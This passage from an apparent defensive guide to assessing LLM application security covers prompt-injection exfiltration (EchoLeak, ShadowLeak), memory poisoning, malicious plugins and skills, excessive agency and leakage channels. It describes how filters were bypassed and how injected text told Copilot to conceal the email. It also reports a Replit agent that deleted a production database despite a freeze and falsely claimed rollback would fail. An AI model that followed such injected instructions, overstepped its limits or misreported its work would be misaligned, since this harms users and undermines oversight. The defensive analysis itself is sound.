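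People make a similar mistake when they mark a document as trusted because an employee chose it. An employee who uploads a supplier's contract has judged it relevant, but they probably haven't read every line, and they can't see hidden text. Their choice does make an attack somewhat harder, since the attacker has to wait for someone to pick the document. The assessment should record that under the attack's difficulty and still treat the contract as untrusted, because the supplier wrote it.

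If nearly every source is untrusted, that label is less useful on its own. The inventory can also record who can write to each source, such as anyone at all, business partners, all employees or two administrators. A policy page that only two administrators can edit deserves less attention than a shared inbox, although an attacker with a stolen administrator password could edit it too.

### Summaries and other derived content

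Suppose the office assistant summarizes each email thread overnight and saves the summaries in the document index. An employee in another department later asks a question, and the application retrieves one of the summaries. A supplier's email may have contained instructions that the model copied into that summary or followed when writing it, yet the summary looks internal because the company's own software produced it.

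In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) uses "trust inheritance" to describe one component accepting another's output without checking it. Besides model output, he discusses text that software extracts from images, responses from connected services, and cached results. He recommends treating transformed content as untrusted until the system has explicitly reclassified it. His own experiments used only text, so his warning about images rests on earlier research, but the same reasoning applies to both because changing a message's form does not remove its author's influence.

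A simple way to apply this is to give any output the trust level of the least trusted input:

trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …, trust(input n))

A summary of nine messages from colleagues and one from a stranger gets the stranger's trust level. A message from another agent likewise gets the level of that agent's least trusted input, so its level in the table depends on what the agent has read.

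The rule is sometimes too strict. If software extracts only a delivery date from an email and rejects anything that isn't a date, instructions can't pass through, but the date may still be false. A person could also compare a summary with its source and approve it. Asking a second model whether the summary looks safe is a weaker check, because that model reads the same untrusted text.

### EchoLeak

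EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official number CVE-2025-32711, is a good test of the inventory because the attacker needed only the email row. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public information, without reproducing it. The attacker had no account with the victim's company and could not ask Copilot anything, but could send an employee an email. Researchers at Aim Security, who discovered the flaw, got from there to the company's data in four steps:

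1. They wrote the email as though it were an ordinary request to its recipient. Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injection, and this wording got past it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, the retrieval step put the email in the same context as internal material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and included sensitive details in a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary external links but missed a less common way of writing them.
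4. The chat window treated the address as an image and tried to load it automatically. A security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. Through that service, the data reached the attacker's server.

Calling EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack can be misleading. The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, but they did have to use Copilot. The email also included instructions for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

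In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the discoverers identify the failed assumption, that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, including the email and the internal files. That is a sensible limit on what the employee may learn, but it ignores that a stranger wrote the email. The image policy depended on another assumption, that a request to a Microsoft address would go no further than Microsoft.

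Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the details became public in June. The GCVE vulnerability database classifies it as an injection flaw in a hosted service, and customers did not have to install anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database gave it a severity score of 7.5, compared with Microsoft's 9.3.

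*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email caused the assistant to search the inbox and put what it found into a link. The attack required the user to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. After that, a team assessing a similar assistant had good reason to put email near the top of its inventory of untrusted inputs. EchoLeak was therefore less surprising than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they describe it as the first known case of someone weaponizing a prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. It also had no known victims, so "weaponizing" is too strong if it implies any.

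A later case, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, visually hidden text in an email could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's address. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's company might have found no trace of it on its computers. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

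### Memory poisoning

EchoLeak required Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email for the question at hand. Memory poisoning removes this requirement for later sessions. An attacker gets false information or an instruction into the application's stored memory, and the application reads it again after the original document is gone. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process in two steps:

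M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here, M is the existing memory and U is the user's request together with any attached document. The memory writer W selects what to save, which gives the updated memory M′. In a later session with a new request U′, the retrieval function R selects relevant memories and the model G produces the answer y. An attacker who controls a document in U can therefore influence y without access to the later session. *MemoryDojo* (2026) builds a benchmark around this kind of single exposure, in which the attacker adds text to one observation in one session and changes nothing in the system prompt, the user's requests or later tool results.

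Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with 700 pairs of documents and false memories. The attacker had no access to the memory and relied on the user to give the assistant a document. When the model controlled its own memory, it saved false preferences or beliefs in 64.2% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for GPT-5.5, with the other models in between. The range was much wider for memories designed to change an agent's actions, from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4.

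The next table shows what happened in later sessions. The ranges cover all six models, with a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve.

| Result | Later request on a related topic | Later request on an unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|
| Application retrieved the false memory | 90–98% | 3–18% |
| Model acted on the memory, if retrieved | 42–89% | 0–17% |
| Whole attack worked, conversation | 41–74% | 0–1% |
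| Whole attack worked, agent actions | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The low rates for unrelated requests are not very reassuring, because an attacker who plants a false bank account for a supplier only needs it to appear when someone asks about paying that supplier.

These rates may not hold for other applications. An automated search had optimized the wording of the attacks. A simpler attack, a fake user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time against both GPT models and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models controlled their own memory, though it reached 79% against DeepSeek V4-Pro. The software around the model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document and memory arrangements of Claude or Gemini. Through the public interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, 24 of 25 attacks worked on each, but the researchers had selected attacks that had already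 succeeded.

In other experiments, too, malicious text was difficult to deal with once stored. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), outside content caused agents to save malicious instructions in an average of 73.7% of attempts for OpenClaw and 66.9% for Claude Code. A defensive prompt prevented many of these writes but gave limited protection once the instructions were in memory. Checking text before saving it is probably worthwhile, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks were much less effective against attacks subtler than a plainly corrupted entry, such as those that stay dormant until a particular context triggers them.

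*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. However much a team restricts memory, the application should record which sources were in the context when it saved each memory. Otherwise, someone who discovers a malicious document in June may have no way to find the memories it created in March.

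### Injections on the live web

Researchers produced the demonstrations above. There is much less evidence of what attackers actually do, and most of it concerns public web pages.

Prompt injections on the open web are still rare, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight per million. Most were aimed at software that collects web pages in bulk. Many were instructions to produce random or repetitive output, while others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing content or to make bots reveal themselves. Adding two smaller data sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

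Google found a similar mixture in its scan of Common Crawl, mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions for AI agents to stay away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated. Google found a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no totals, so the increase could represent very few pages.

Both scans began by searching for typical injection phrases, so they would probably have missed an injection worded as an ordinary business request, like EchoLeak's. They also excluded private email and most social media. Their totals are best read as a minimum for one kind of source.

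*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious attempts. One scam advertisement contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Other pages tried to get agents to delete a database, make a donation or send $5,000 to an attacker's account. The article claims that attackers are "actively weaponizing" the technique, but Unit 42 can see little of what succeeded, which is partly why it rates each case's severity by what the attacker wanted. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad reviewer in actual use.

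Criminals may be preparing to do this on a larger scale. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that they are developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. Developing these tools is evidence of interest, and ready-made tools would make attacks easier, but it does not confirm that any theft has occurred.

An assessor should record attempts, successful tests and confirmed harm separately, because they are evidence of different things. Attempts found on the web show that people already write there with AI systems in mind, which would matter to the office assistant if the company added web search. The counts of these attempts do not show that its mailbox is safe, because none of the scans covered it and researchers had working attacks on a similar product in 2024 and 2025.

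## Assessing third-party plugins

The input inventory lists a plugin as a source of text. A plugin may also run its own code, hold passwords and receive company data, so it needs a separate review. The office assistant's package-tracking plugin shows employees only delivery dates, but another company wrote its code and can change it.

Many plugins are now either Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers or agent skills. MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way for LLM applications to connect to outside tools and data. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. It can run on the user's computer, with that user's access to files, or on its developer's servers. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for the model, often with scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent loads a skill, it follows the instructions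 and runs the scripts with whatever access it already has.

### Four kinds of plugin risk

A plugin can cause harm whether its author is hostile or honest. The table separates four cases because a check that works for one may be useless for another.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Evidence a reviewer can obtain | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile plugin | Its code, its description and everything it returns | The publisher's identity, the source code, its behavior on an isolated test machine | Reject it, or remove it and replace any credentials it could reach |
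| Honest plugin with a software flaw | Input that triggers the flaw | Vulnerability records, the version number, a code scan, the developer's record of fixing flaws | Update it, or isolate it until there is a fix |
| Honest plugin that relays hostile content | Text in the data it returns, such as a delivery note | A list of who can write to that data | Treat its results as untrusted input |
| Honest plugin with more access than it needs | Nothing at first, but an attacker who manipulates the model or breaks into the plugin gains the extra access | A comparison of its access with its task | Take away the extra access |

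Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly distinguish attackers who control outside content from those who tamper with packages or tool descriptions. They recommend source labels and isolation against the first group, and signed software and dependency scanning against the second. A digital signature on the package-tracking plugin would help establish who published it, but would not protect against hostile delivery notes.

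Hostility is the hardest of the four to establish. A reviewer can tell that a plugin reads passwords, but the code may look the same whether its author wants to log in to a service or steal from it.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examines OpenAI's plugin store for ChatGPT. OpenAI has since replaced those plugins, so the findings are out of date, but its framework is still useful.

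The framework has three parties: users, plugins and the platform that runs the model. The researchers assumed that none of the three could trust the others. They started with attacks on earlier systems that allowed third-party software, such as phones and web browsers, and kept those that were possible given each party's capabilities. To find new attacks, they used attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it. They then grouped the attacks by who attacks whom, by goal and by method. For example, a plugin designed to harvest user data could require an unnecessary account, or request the user's whole question from the model when a few keywords would do.

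To test the framework, the researchers collected the descriptions and interface specifications of 268 plugins in June 2023, plus a few later ones, and read them by hand. They could not inspect the code on the developers' servers. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. They revised the framework whenever they found a new attack or learned that one was infeasible. The table gives their main counts.

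| Attacker's goal | Plugins with the capability |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Harvest user data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over the user's computer | 2 |

These plugins could have done harm, but the researchers did not claim that any had. One of the 35 that could harvest data turned conversations into PDF files, so it needed to receive the conversations. The two in the last row helped users manage their servers. ChatSSHPlug prompted users for a password or private key. AutoInfra1 prompted users to add its own key to their server, which gave it access without collecting any secret.

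OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed and said that users and other plugins were also at risk. The larger counts in the table mostly concern harm to users, so a company whose employees used the plugins would have had to consider these issues even if OpenAI was right about its platform.

### How descriptions steer the model

When an application connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The application puts this list in the context so that the model can decide which tool to call. The plugin's author has therefore written part of the context before the model calls anything. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several kinds of vulnerability to agents reading these descriptions as trusted text.

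In a tool-description attack, a tool's developer uses its description to change what the model does. ChatGPT's plugins had one description for people and another for the model, so a user could read the store page without seeing what the model was told. According to Iqbal and colleagues, AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, instructed ChatGPT to reply in English. ChatGPT then did so for the whole session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. This was only a nuisance, but a hostile developer could have used the same method to collect data.

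A plugin's description can also affect the use of other plugins. Expedia's description included an instruction to "ALWAYS" use Expedia for travel questions. When the researchers installed Expedia's plugin with two competitors, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which they preferred. In another test, they enabled a plugin from the shop Tira and one from a third-party service. ChatGPT used the third-party plugin even though they said they wanted to buy from Tira.

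Plugins can expose each other's data because they share a conversation. For example, one PDF plugin received login credentials that were in the conversation it exported.

Suppose the package-tracking company uses its plugin's description to ask the office assistant for the full text of any email that mentions an order, supposedly to improve matching. The model might send customers' correspondence to the tracking company, even though no email contains an injection and the software has no flaw. A reviewer should read every description exactly as the model receives it, and test the plugin alongside the others that employees use. The 2023 tests show how diversion can happen, but the paper gives no success rates, and current models may respond differently.

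### Why approval at installation expires

A reviewer approves only the version they saw. If a plugin runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change the code without changing anything on the user's computer. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server changes what its tools do after the user has agreed to them. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but the developers hosted the code. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that the platform host it instead, so it could review every update.

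Software on the company's own computers can also change through updates. The package postmark-mcp, published on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, was presented as a way to connect AI applications to Postmark, a service that sends email for businesses. In its security alert, Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, whose author built trust over 15 versions and then used version 1.0.16 to secretly send a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server. The Stack reports that the package otherwise worked as intended, so it would have passed an ordinary functional test.

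ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15, 2025, and the malicious version to September 17. If those dates are right, the 15 harmless versions were released over about two days, and a reviewer who took the version number as a sign of maturity would have been misled.

An attacker can also hijack a legitimate project. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets applications use models from different suppliers through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python registry PyPI on March 24, 2026. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Willison explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth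 in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, so testing it after installation would have been too late.

Plugins may depend on LiteLLM, though it is not usually a plugin. According to its advisory, MCP servers and agent frameworks could have installed the malicious versions automatically. People who used the official Docker image (a ready-made package of the software and its components) were safe because the image pinned its dependencies, meaning it specified their exact versions so that the software wouldn't fetch newer ones.

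LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its release process. Integrity360, a security company, says LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner's version either, and that a malicious version stole the token for publishing releases. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the owner's account closed the public report of the problem while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch, which first alerted PyPI, suspected that the attacker controlled that account. A company should therefore have a source of security warnings besides the project's own page.

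### Software flaws in honest plugins

Pinning can keep a vulnerable version in use, as the mcp-remote flaw (CVE-2025-6514) illustrates. BeyondMachines describes mcp-remote as a go-between that lets applications supporting only local MCP servers connect to remote ones, and reports more than 437,000 downloads. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) reports that a malicious server could run commands on the user's computer. When a user connected, the server supplied a web address for the login page. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 opened that address without checking it properly, so a specially written one could make the computer run a command.

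JFrog gave the flaw a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. According to the record from INCIBE-CERT, Spain's cybersecurity response team, the attacker needed no existing access but did need some action by the user. The attack took place during the connection, so declining to use the server's tools would not have protected the user. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-6514 mcp-remote* (2025) lists versions before 0.1.16 as vulnerable. A company that had pinned 0.1.15 and stopped following security notices would have kept the flaw indefinitely.

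It is unclear how common such flaws are. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 of 119 public vulnerability records as genuine MCP vulnerabilities, most of them critical or high in severity. Some of the excluded records used "MCP" to mean something else. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that 35 of 116 records concerned open-source MCP servers. Adding developers' own advisories and bug reports brought its count to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Neither total shows what share of servers are vulnerable, and a server may have no recorded vulnerabilities only because nobody has examined it.

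Padilla tested live servers instead. In July 2026, he confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection and unauthorized access to files. Of the servers he tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access without sharing a password. This figure may overstate the risk, since some servers may have used other kinds of keys, and public data such as a bus timetable needs no login. He also counted 687 tools that could run system commands and had no access controls, which is more worrying.

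Padilla also found that 41.6% of the 464 servers in one scan had disappeared three days later. He attributes this to developers releasing software quickly without a security review, but some of the servers may have been demonstrations or have moved to a new address. A company that relies on a small developer's server should plan for the possibility that the server will disappear and that someone else could take over its address.

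### Malicious and over-privileged skills

Published estimates of how many skills are malicious differ enormously.

| Study | Skills examined | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380, in January 2026 | 157 malicious (0.16%) | Behavior in a sandbox, then human review |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309, in July and August 2026 | 338 malicious or suspicious (5.4%) | Scores from AI models |

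Both studies covered the marketplace skillsmp, where the rates were 0.19% and, on a slightly broader measure, 6.6%, about 35 times higher. Liu and colleagues ran only skills that matched suspicious patterns, for at most 60 seconds each, so they probably missed some. Pandey and colleagues had not finished checking their flagged skills by hand, and about a third of those with any sign of a threat were openly offensive security tools. They also left out the most and least popular skills. Repeat scans of 89 skills gave the same verdict only 84% of the time. The marketplace may also have changed in the months between the studies. Neither figure is a good estimate of the chance that the next skill a company installs will be hostile.

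Most known malicious skills came from a few sources. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from another marketplace, ClawHub, and found that 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before doing an apparently harmless task. Rejecting skills that need unfamiliar software would have stopped most of these, though attackers could easily change tactics. Such counts also depend on whether republished copies are counted separately, as they were in the 76 malicious skills that *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed on ClawHub.

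Automated scanners can help, but their results need checking. Liu and colleagues report that at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best method that only read the files were confirmed as malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a method that did much better, with reviewers confirming 83% of the flagged skills they could classify. The method found 82 skills that hid an attack behind legitimate functions, the kind a hurried reviewer would be most likely to approve.

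Excess access is a more common problem than malice. Pandey and colleagues found that 70% of skills had at least one elevated capability, such as writing files or using the network, and about half could run system commands. Of the 1,621 skills at the two highest levels of exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of malicious intent, so a review that looked only for malice would pass four-fifths of them. A model inferred the skills' potential capabilities from their files, and only about one skill in twelve ran a system command during testing. The prompts used to produce the scores are not public, and three of the five authors work at the same company, Metano Labs.

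A skill's declared permissions are of little use for finding excess access. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header declared any, and 59% of those declarations understated what the skill could do. The declaration lists tools that the agent may use without asking, so a longer list means fewer confirmation prompts. It is easy to misread as a limit, but it does not prevent the skill from using other tools.

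### A review procedure

For the package-tracking plugin, a reviewer could work through six steps and record the evidence for each.

1. **Publisher.** Start from the tracking company's own documentation and follow its link to the plugin. Searching a registry by name is risky. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database by leaving out the publisher's prefix. It ran code on installation and sent out the computer's name.

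2. **Permissions.** Write down what the task needs, which is to look up one tracking number and return a status. Compare that with what the plugin can actually reach, whatever it declares. This plugin has no need to read mail or run system commands.

3. **Credentials.** Give the plugin its own key, limited to tracking, that the company can cancel without disrupting anything else. If the plugin runs on a company computer, keep other secrets out of its reach. The LiteLLM attack looked for every credential it could find on the machine, including those for unrelated services.

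4. **Version pinning.** Pin the plugin and its dependencies, which few skill authors do. Of the 2,871 skills that declared dependencies, Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 left at least one unpinned. Waiting before routine updates also helps, but the right delay is uncertain. One day would have avoided the LiteLLM attack, whereas OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public record for postmark-mcp, appeared nine days after the malicious version. Urgent security fixes need a faster route. If the plugin runs remotely, the company cannot pin it, but it can save the approved tool descriptions and block the plugin when they change. This won't reveal a change in the code behind an unchanged description.

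5. **Data sent out.** Run the plugin on an isolated machine with a test mailbox, an invented order and fake passwords, then record everything it transmits. Liu and colleagues used fake credentials in this way to catch skills that stole them. For a plugin that sends email, check the complete list of recipients, including blind copies. That check would have caught version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp but not the versions before it, so the reviewer should repeat the test after each update.

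6. **Removal.** Decide before installation who can disable the plugin and how quickly. When the author of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm, the copies that people had already installed kept working. Users had to delete these themselves and replace any credentials that might have leaked. Pandey and colleagues also found skills with setup scripts that change an agent's permanent settings, so deleting the skill's folder may not undo everything. The person who removes a plugin should restore the settings from a copy made before installation and check the stored memory for text that came from the plugin.

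## Assessing the actions a model can trigger

An LLM application with no plugins can still do damage through functions the company wrote itself. The office assistant can search mail, create calendar entries and send messages. Employees want all three functions, but a manipulated or mistaken model could misuse any of them. The assessor therefore has to identify the worst each action could do, whatever caused the model to request it.

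### Excessive agency and its three causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model malfunction. Prompt injection is one possible trigger. A badly worded request from an honest user is another. OWASP gives three causes:

- Excessive functionality means that the model can call functions its task doesn't need. For example, a developer wants the model to read documents but installs a plugin that can also delete them.
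- Excessive permissions means that the account behind a function can do more than the task requires, as when a function that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also change records.
- Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without any independent confirmation.

The three often occur together, but autonomy can be excessive on its own. Suppose a developer writes a function to help employees clear old entries from their calendars. The function can only delete calendar entries, and it runs under the employee's own login, which can change only that employee's calendar. The task needs both the function and the permission. But the function deletes entries immediately, without first showing the employee a list. If an employee asks the assistant to clear Thursday and the model takes this to mean every Thursday, the function deletes months of meetings.

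Functionality and permissions limit each other. Unless the function's code has a flaw, the model can cause only what a function offers and the account allows:

possible actions = functions offered ∩ operations permitted

A document plugin with an unwanted delete function can't delete anything if its account is read-only. The function is still worth removing, because otherwise the only protection is a setting that an administrator might change for an unrelated reason.

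OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarizes incoming mail using a plugin that can also send it. A malicious email gets the assistant to forward private messages to the attacker. OWASP suggests a plugin that only reads mail, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send", any of which would stop the forwarding. The office assistant is a harder case because employees do want it to send mail, though not during every task. Agency is easier to reduce one task at a time than for the whole application. The job that summarizes threads overnight could run with a read-only login, while the function for sending mail is available only when an employee asks for it.

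### The confused deputy

The question of whose permission an action uses is older than language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls it a nearly true story, with inessential details changed. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Lecture slides from UT Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what went wrong:

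1. The compiler had permission to update a billing file, which customers could not change themselves.
2. A new feature let customers choose the file in which the compiler would save debugging information.
3. A customer could enter the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The access check worked as designed, but the compiler had authority from both the customer and the system, and it used the system's authority on the customer's behalf. The incident persuaded Hardy that computers needed capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. A customer who named a debugging file would then also have to give the compiler the right to write to it, and no customer had that right for the billing file.

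An LLM application can become a confused deputy when one of its functions uses a powerful shared account. In OWASP's example, a function meant to read the current user's documents connects with an account that can open everyone's. An employee could then ask for a colleague's files and get them. The older remedy of running the function under the requesting employee's login works in this case.

In the second case, an outsider's email leads the model to call a function under the employee's login. Running the function with the employee's permissions doesn't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to send mail. The function receives only a tool call, with no reliable indication of whose words led to it. Even careful individual permissions therefore protect employees much less from people who email them than from each other.

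### Rating each action

The rating starts with a list of the functions the running application offers the model. A recording of the model's context is a better source than the design documents because, as OWASP warns, plugins from an early trial may remain available after developers have chosen a replacement. For each function, the assessor considers the most harmful arguments the function would accept and answers six questions.

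1. *Whose authority does it use?* The answer should name the account, such as the employee's login or a shared service account, and everything that account can reach.

2. *What can it change?* An open-ended function, such as one that runs any command, gets the rating of the worst command it would run. If the application only needs to save a file, OWASP recommends a function that does only that.

3. *Can someone undo it?* The assessor records who can do so, how long it takes and when someone last tried it. An untested backup is only a partial answer.

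4. *Who receives the result?* Recipients include anyone who gets a copy, a notification or an error message.

5. *How often can it repeat?* OWASP points out that a rate limit doesn't prevent harmful actions, but gives people more time to notice them. The worst case is roughly

   actions before someone stops it = hourly limit × hours until someone notices

With a limit of 30 messages an hour, a fault that starts at 6 p.m. and goes unnoticed until 8 a.m. could produce 420 messages. The limit is much less useful against data theft, which may take only one message.

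6. *What checks does it pass outside the model?* Only checks by ordinary software or a person count. OWASP recommends that the system receiving a request decide whether to authorize it, instead of leaving that to the model. A line in the system prompt that forbids email to outsiders may influence the model, but it is not a check in this sense.

The table applies these questions to the office assistant. A high rating means the action can't be undone or can reach outsiders, and no outside check would stop the worst case. A medium rating means the action can change something people rely on, but someone could restore it. All other actions are rated low.

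| Question | Search mail | Create calendar entry | Send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Employee's login | Employee's login | Employee's login |
| What it can change | Nothing | The employee's calendar and any guests' calendars | What recipients believe the employee has said or agreed to |
| Can someone undo it? | Nothing to undo | Yes, but guests may already have read the invitation | No |
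| Who receives the result | The application and the model's supplier | The employee and any guests | Any address |
| How often it can repeat | 20 searches per request | No limit | 30 messages an hour |
| Checks outside the model | The mail server allows access only to the employee's mailbox | None | The hourly limit |
| Rating | Low on its own | High if it accepts outside guests, otherwise medium | High |

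A reviewer would be most likely to underrate the calendar function. Calendar software commonly emails each guest an invitation containing the event's title and description. If the model can fill in the guest list, it can send text to any address, even if the team has disabled the email function. Recording a supplier's delivery doesn't require guests, so the developer could remove the guest field without making the assistant worse at the task.

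These ratings describe the harm an action could do, not how likely that harm is. Each rating also covers only one action. Searching mail is rated low, but the search results are what an attacker would want the assistant to send.

### Read-only actions that leak data

An action that changes nothing can still leak data, because a request carries information to whoever receives it. When an application fetches a web page, the page's server receives the requested address. If the model composed that address, it may contain part of a private email. An attacker who controls the server can record the address, even if the page is empty.

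Remote images can leak data in the same way, as in EchoLeak. The chat panel contacts the image's server without the model calling a function, so a list of functions the model can call won't include this action.

One possible defense is to fetch only addresses that already appeared in an email or on a web page, so that the model can't add private text to them. This reduces the leak but doesn't close it. An attacker could supply several addresses and have the model choose between them according to what it has read. A choice from n addresses can reveal up to

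log₂(n) bits per request

If a model can choose among 32 addresses, each request can send 5 bits, enough to identify one letter of the alphabet. Eight requests could spell out an eight-letter password. The application therefore needs limits on which sites it contacts and how often. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP, in its 2026 list, recommends restricting a model's access to network resources for this reason.

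The same calculation helps with the package-tracking plugin. Every lookup sends the tracking company whatever the model put in the tracking-number field. If the function accepts any text, a lookup could send an entire email. If it accepts only 12 digits, one lookup can carry at most about 40 bits. The application would still need to limit the number of lookups, but large-scale data theft would be much slower and easier to notice.

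### Output as an action

Some applications give the model no functions to call but still act on its output by passing it to a program that interprets it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares this to giving users indirect access to additional functionality, because a user's input can control what the model produces. The possible results depend on the program that receives the output. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists results ranging from malicious scripts in a browser to an attacker running code on the company's servers.

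If the application inserts the model's answer into a web page without neutralizing any code in it, a script in the answer runs in the employee's browser, inside their signed-in session. The script can then do much of what the employee could do on that site. If a log viewer displays old answers as web content, the script could also run days later in the session of an administrator who did not ask the question.

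Parameterized queries, which prevent SQL injection, don't help when the model writes the SQL command itself. The permissions of the database account then determine the worst outcome. An account that can only read a table of products limits the damage far more reliably than telling the model not to delete anything.

Coding agents often have access to a shell, a program that runs typed commands and can usually do anything that the account running it can do. A list of an agent's other functions is then nearly irrelevant to assessing what actions it can take. For example, an agent without a delete function can still delete files by running a command.

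The list of actions should include every program that interprets the model's output, and the assessor should answer the six questions for each. Plain text on a screen needs no separate entry, although an employee may still act on a wrong answer.

### Harm without an attacker

The six questions apply whether or not anyone is attacking the application. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports his claim that he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

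The agent then falsely reported that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. The way to establish whether an action can be undone is therefore to check the documentation and run a test before deployment, rather than ask the agent afterwards.

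Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The cause is less certain. The agent's messages attributed the deletion to panic after some queries returned nothing, but this is weak evidence because a model can produce plausible but false explanations of its behavior.

In OWASP's terms, the agent had excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Its functionality was arguably reasonable, because a coding agent needs to run database commands. But it could reach the live database while doing development work, and the freeze was only an instruction that no software outside the model enforced.

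Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the most valuable for preventing a repeat, because it doesn't depend on the model correctly following the user's instructions. Rollback helps only after the damage is done, and users have to remember to turn on the planning mode.

A filter for malicious input would not have prevented this incident, because there was no malicious input. An application can therefore need strict limits on its actions even if everyone who writes to it is honest, though one incident can't show how often agents make such mistakes.

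### The model as a source of risk

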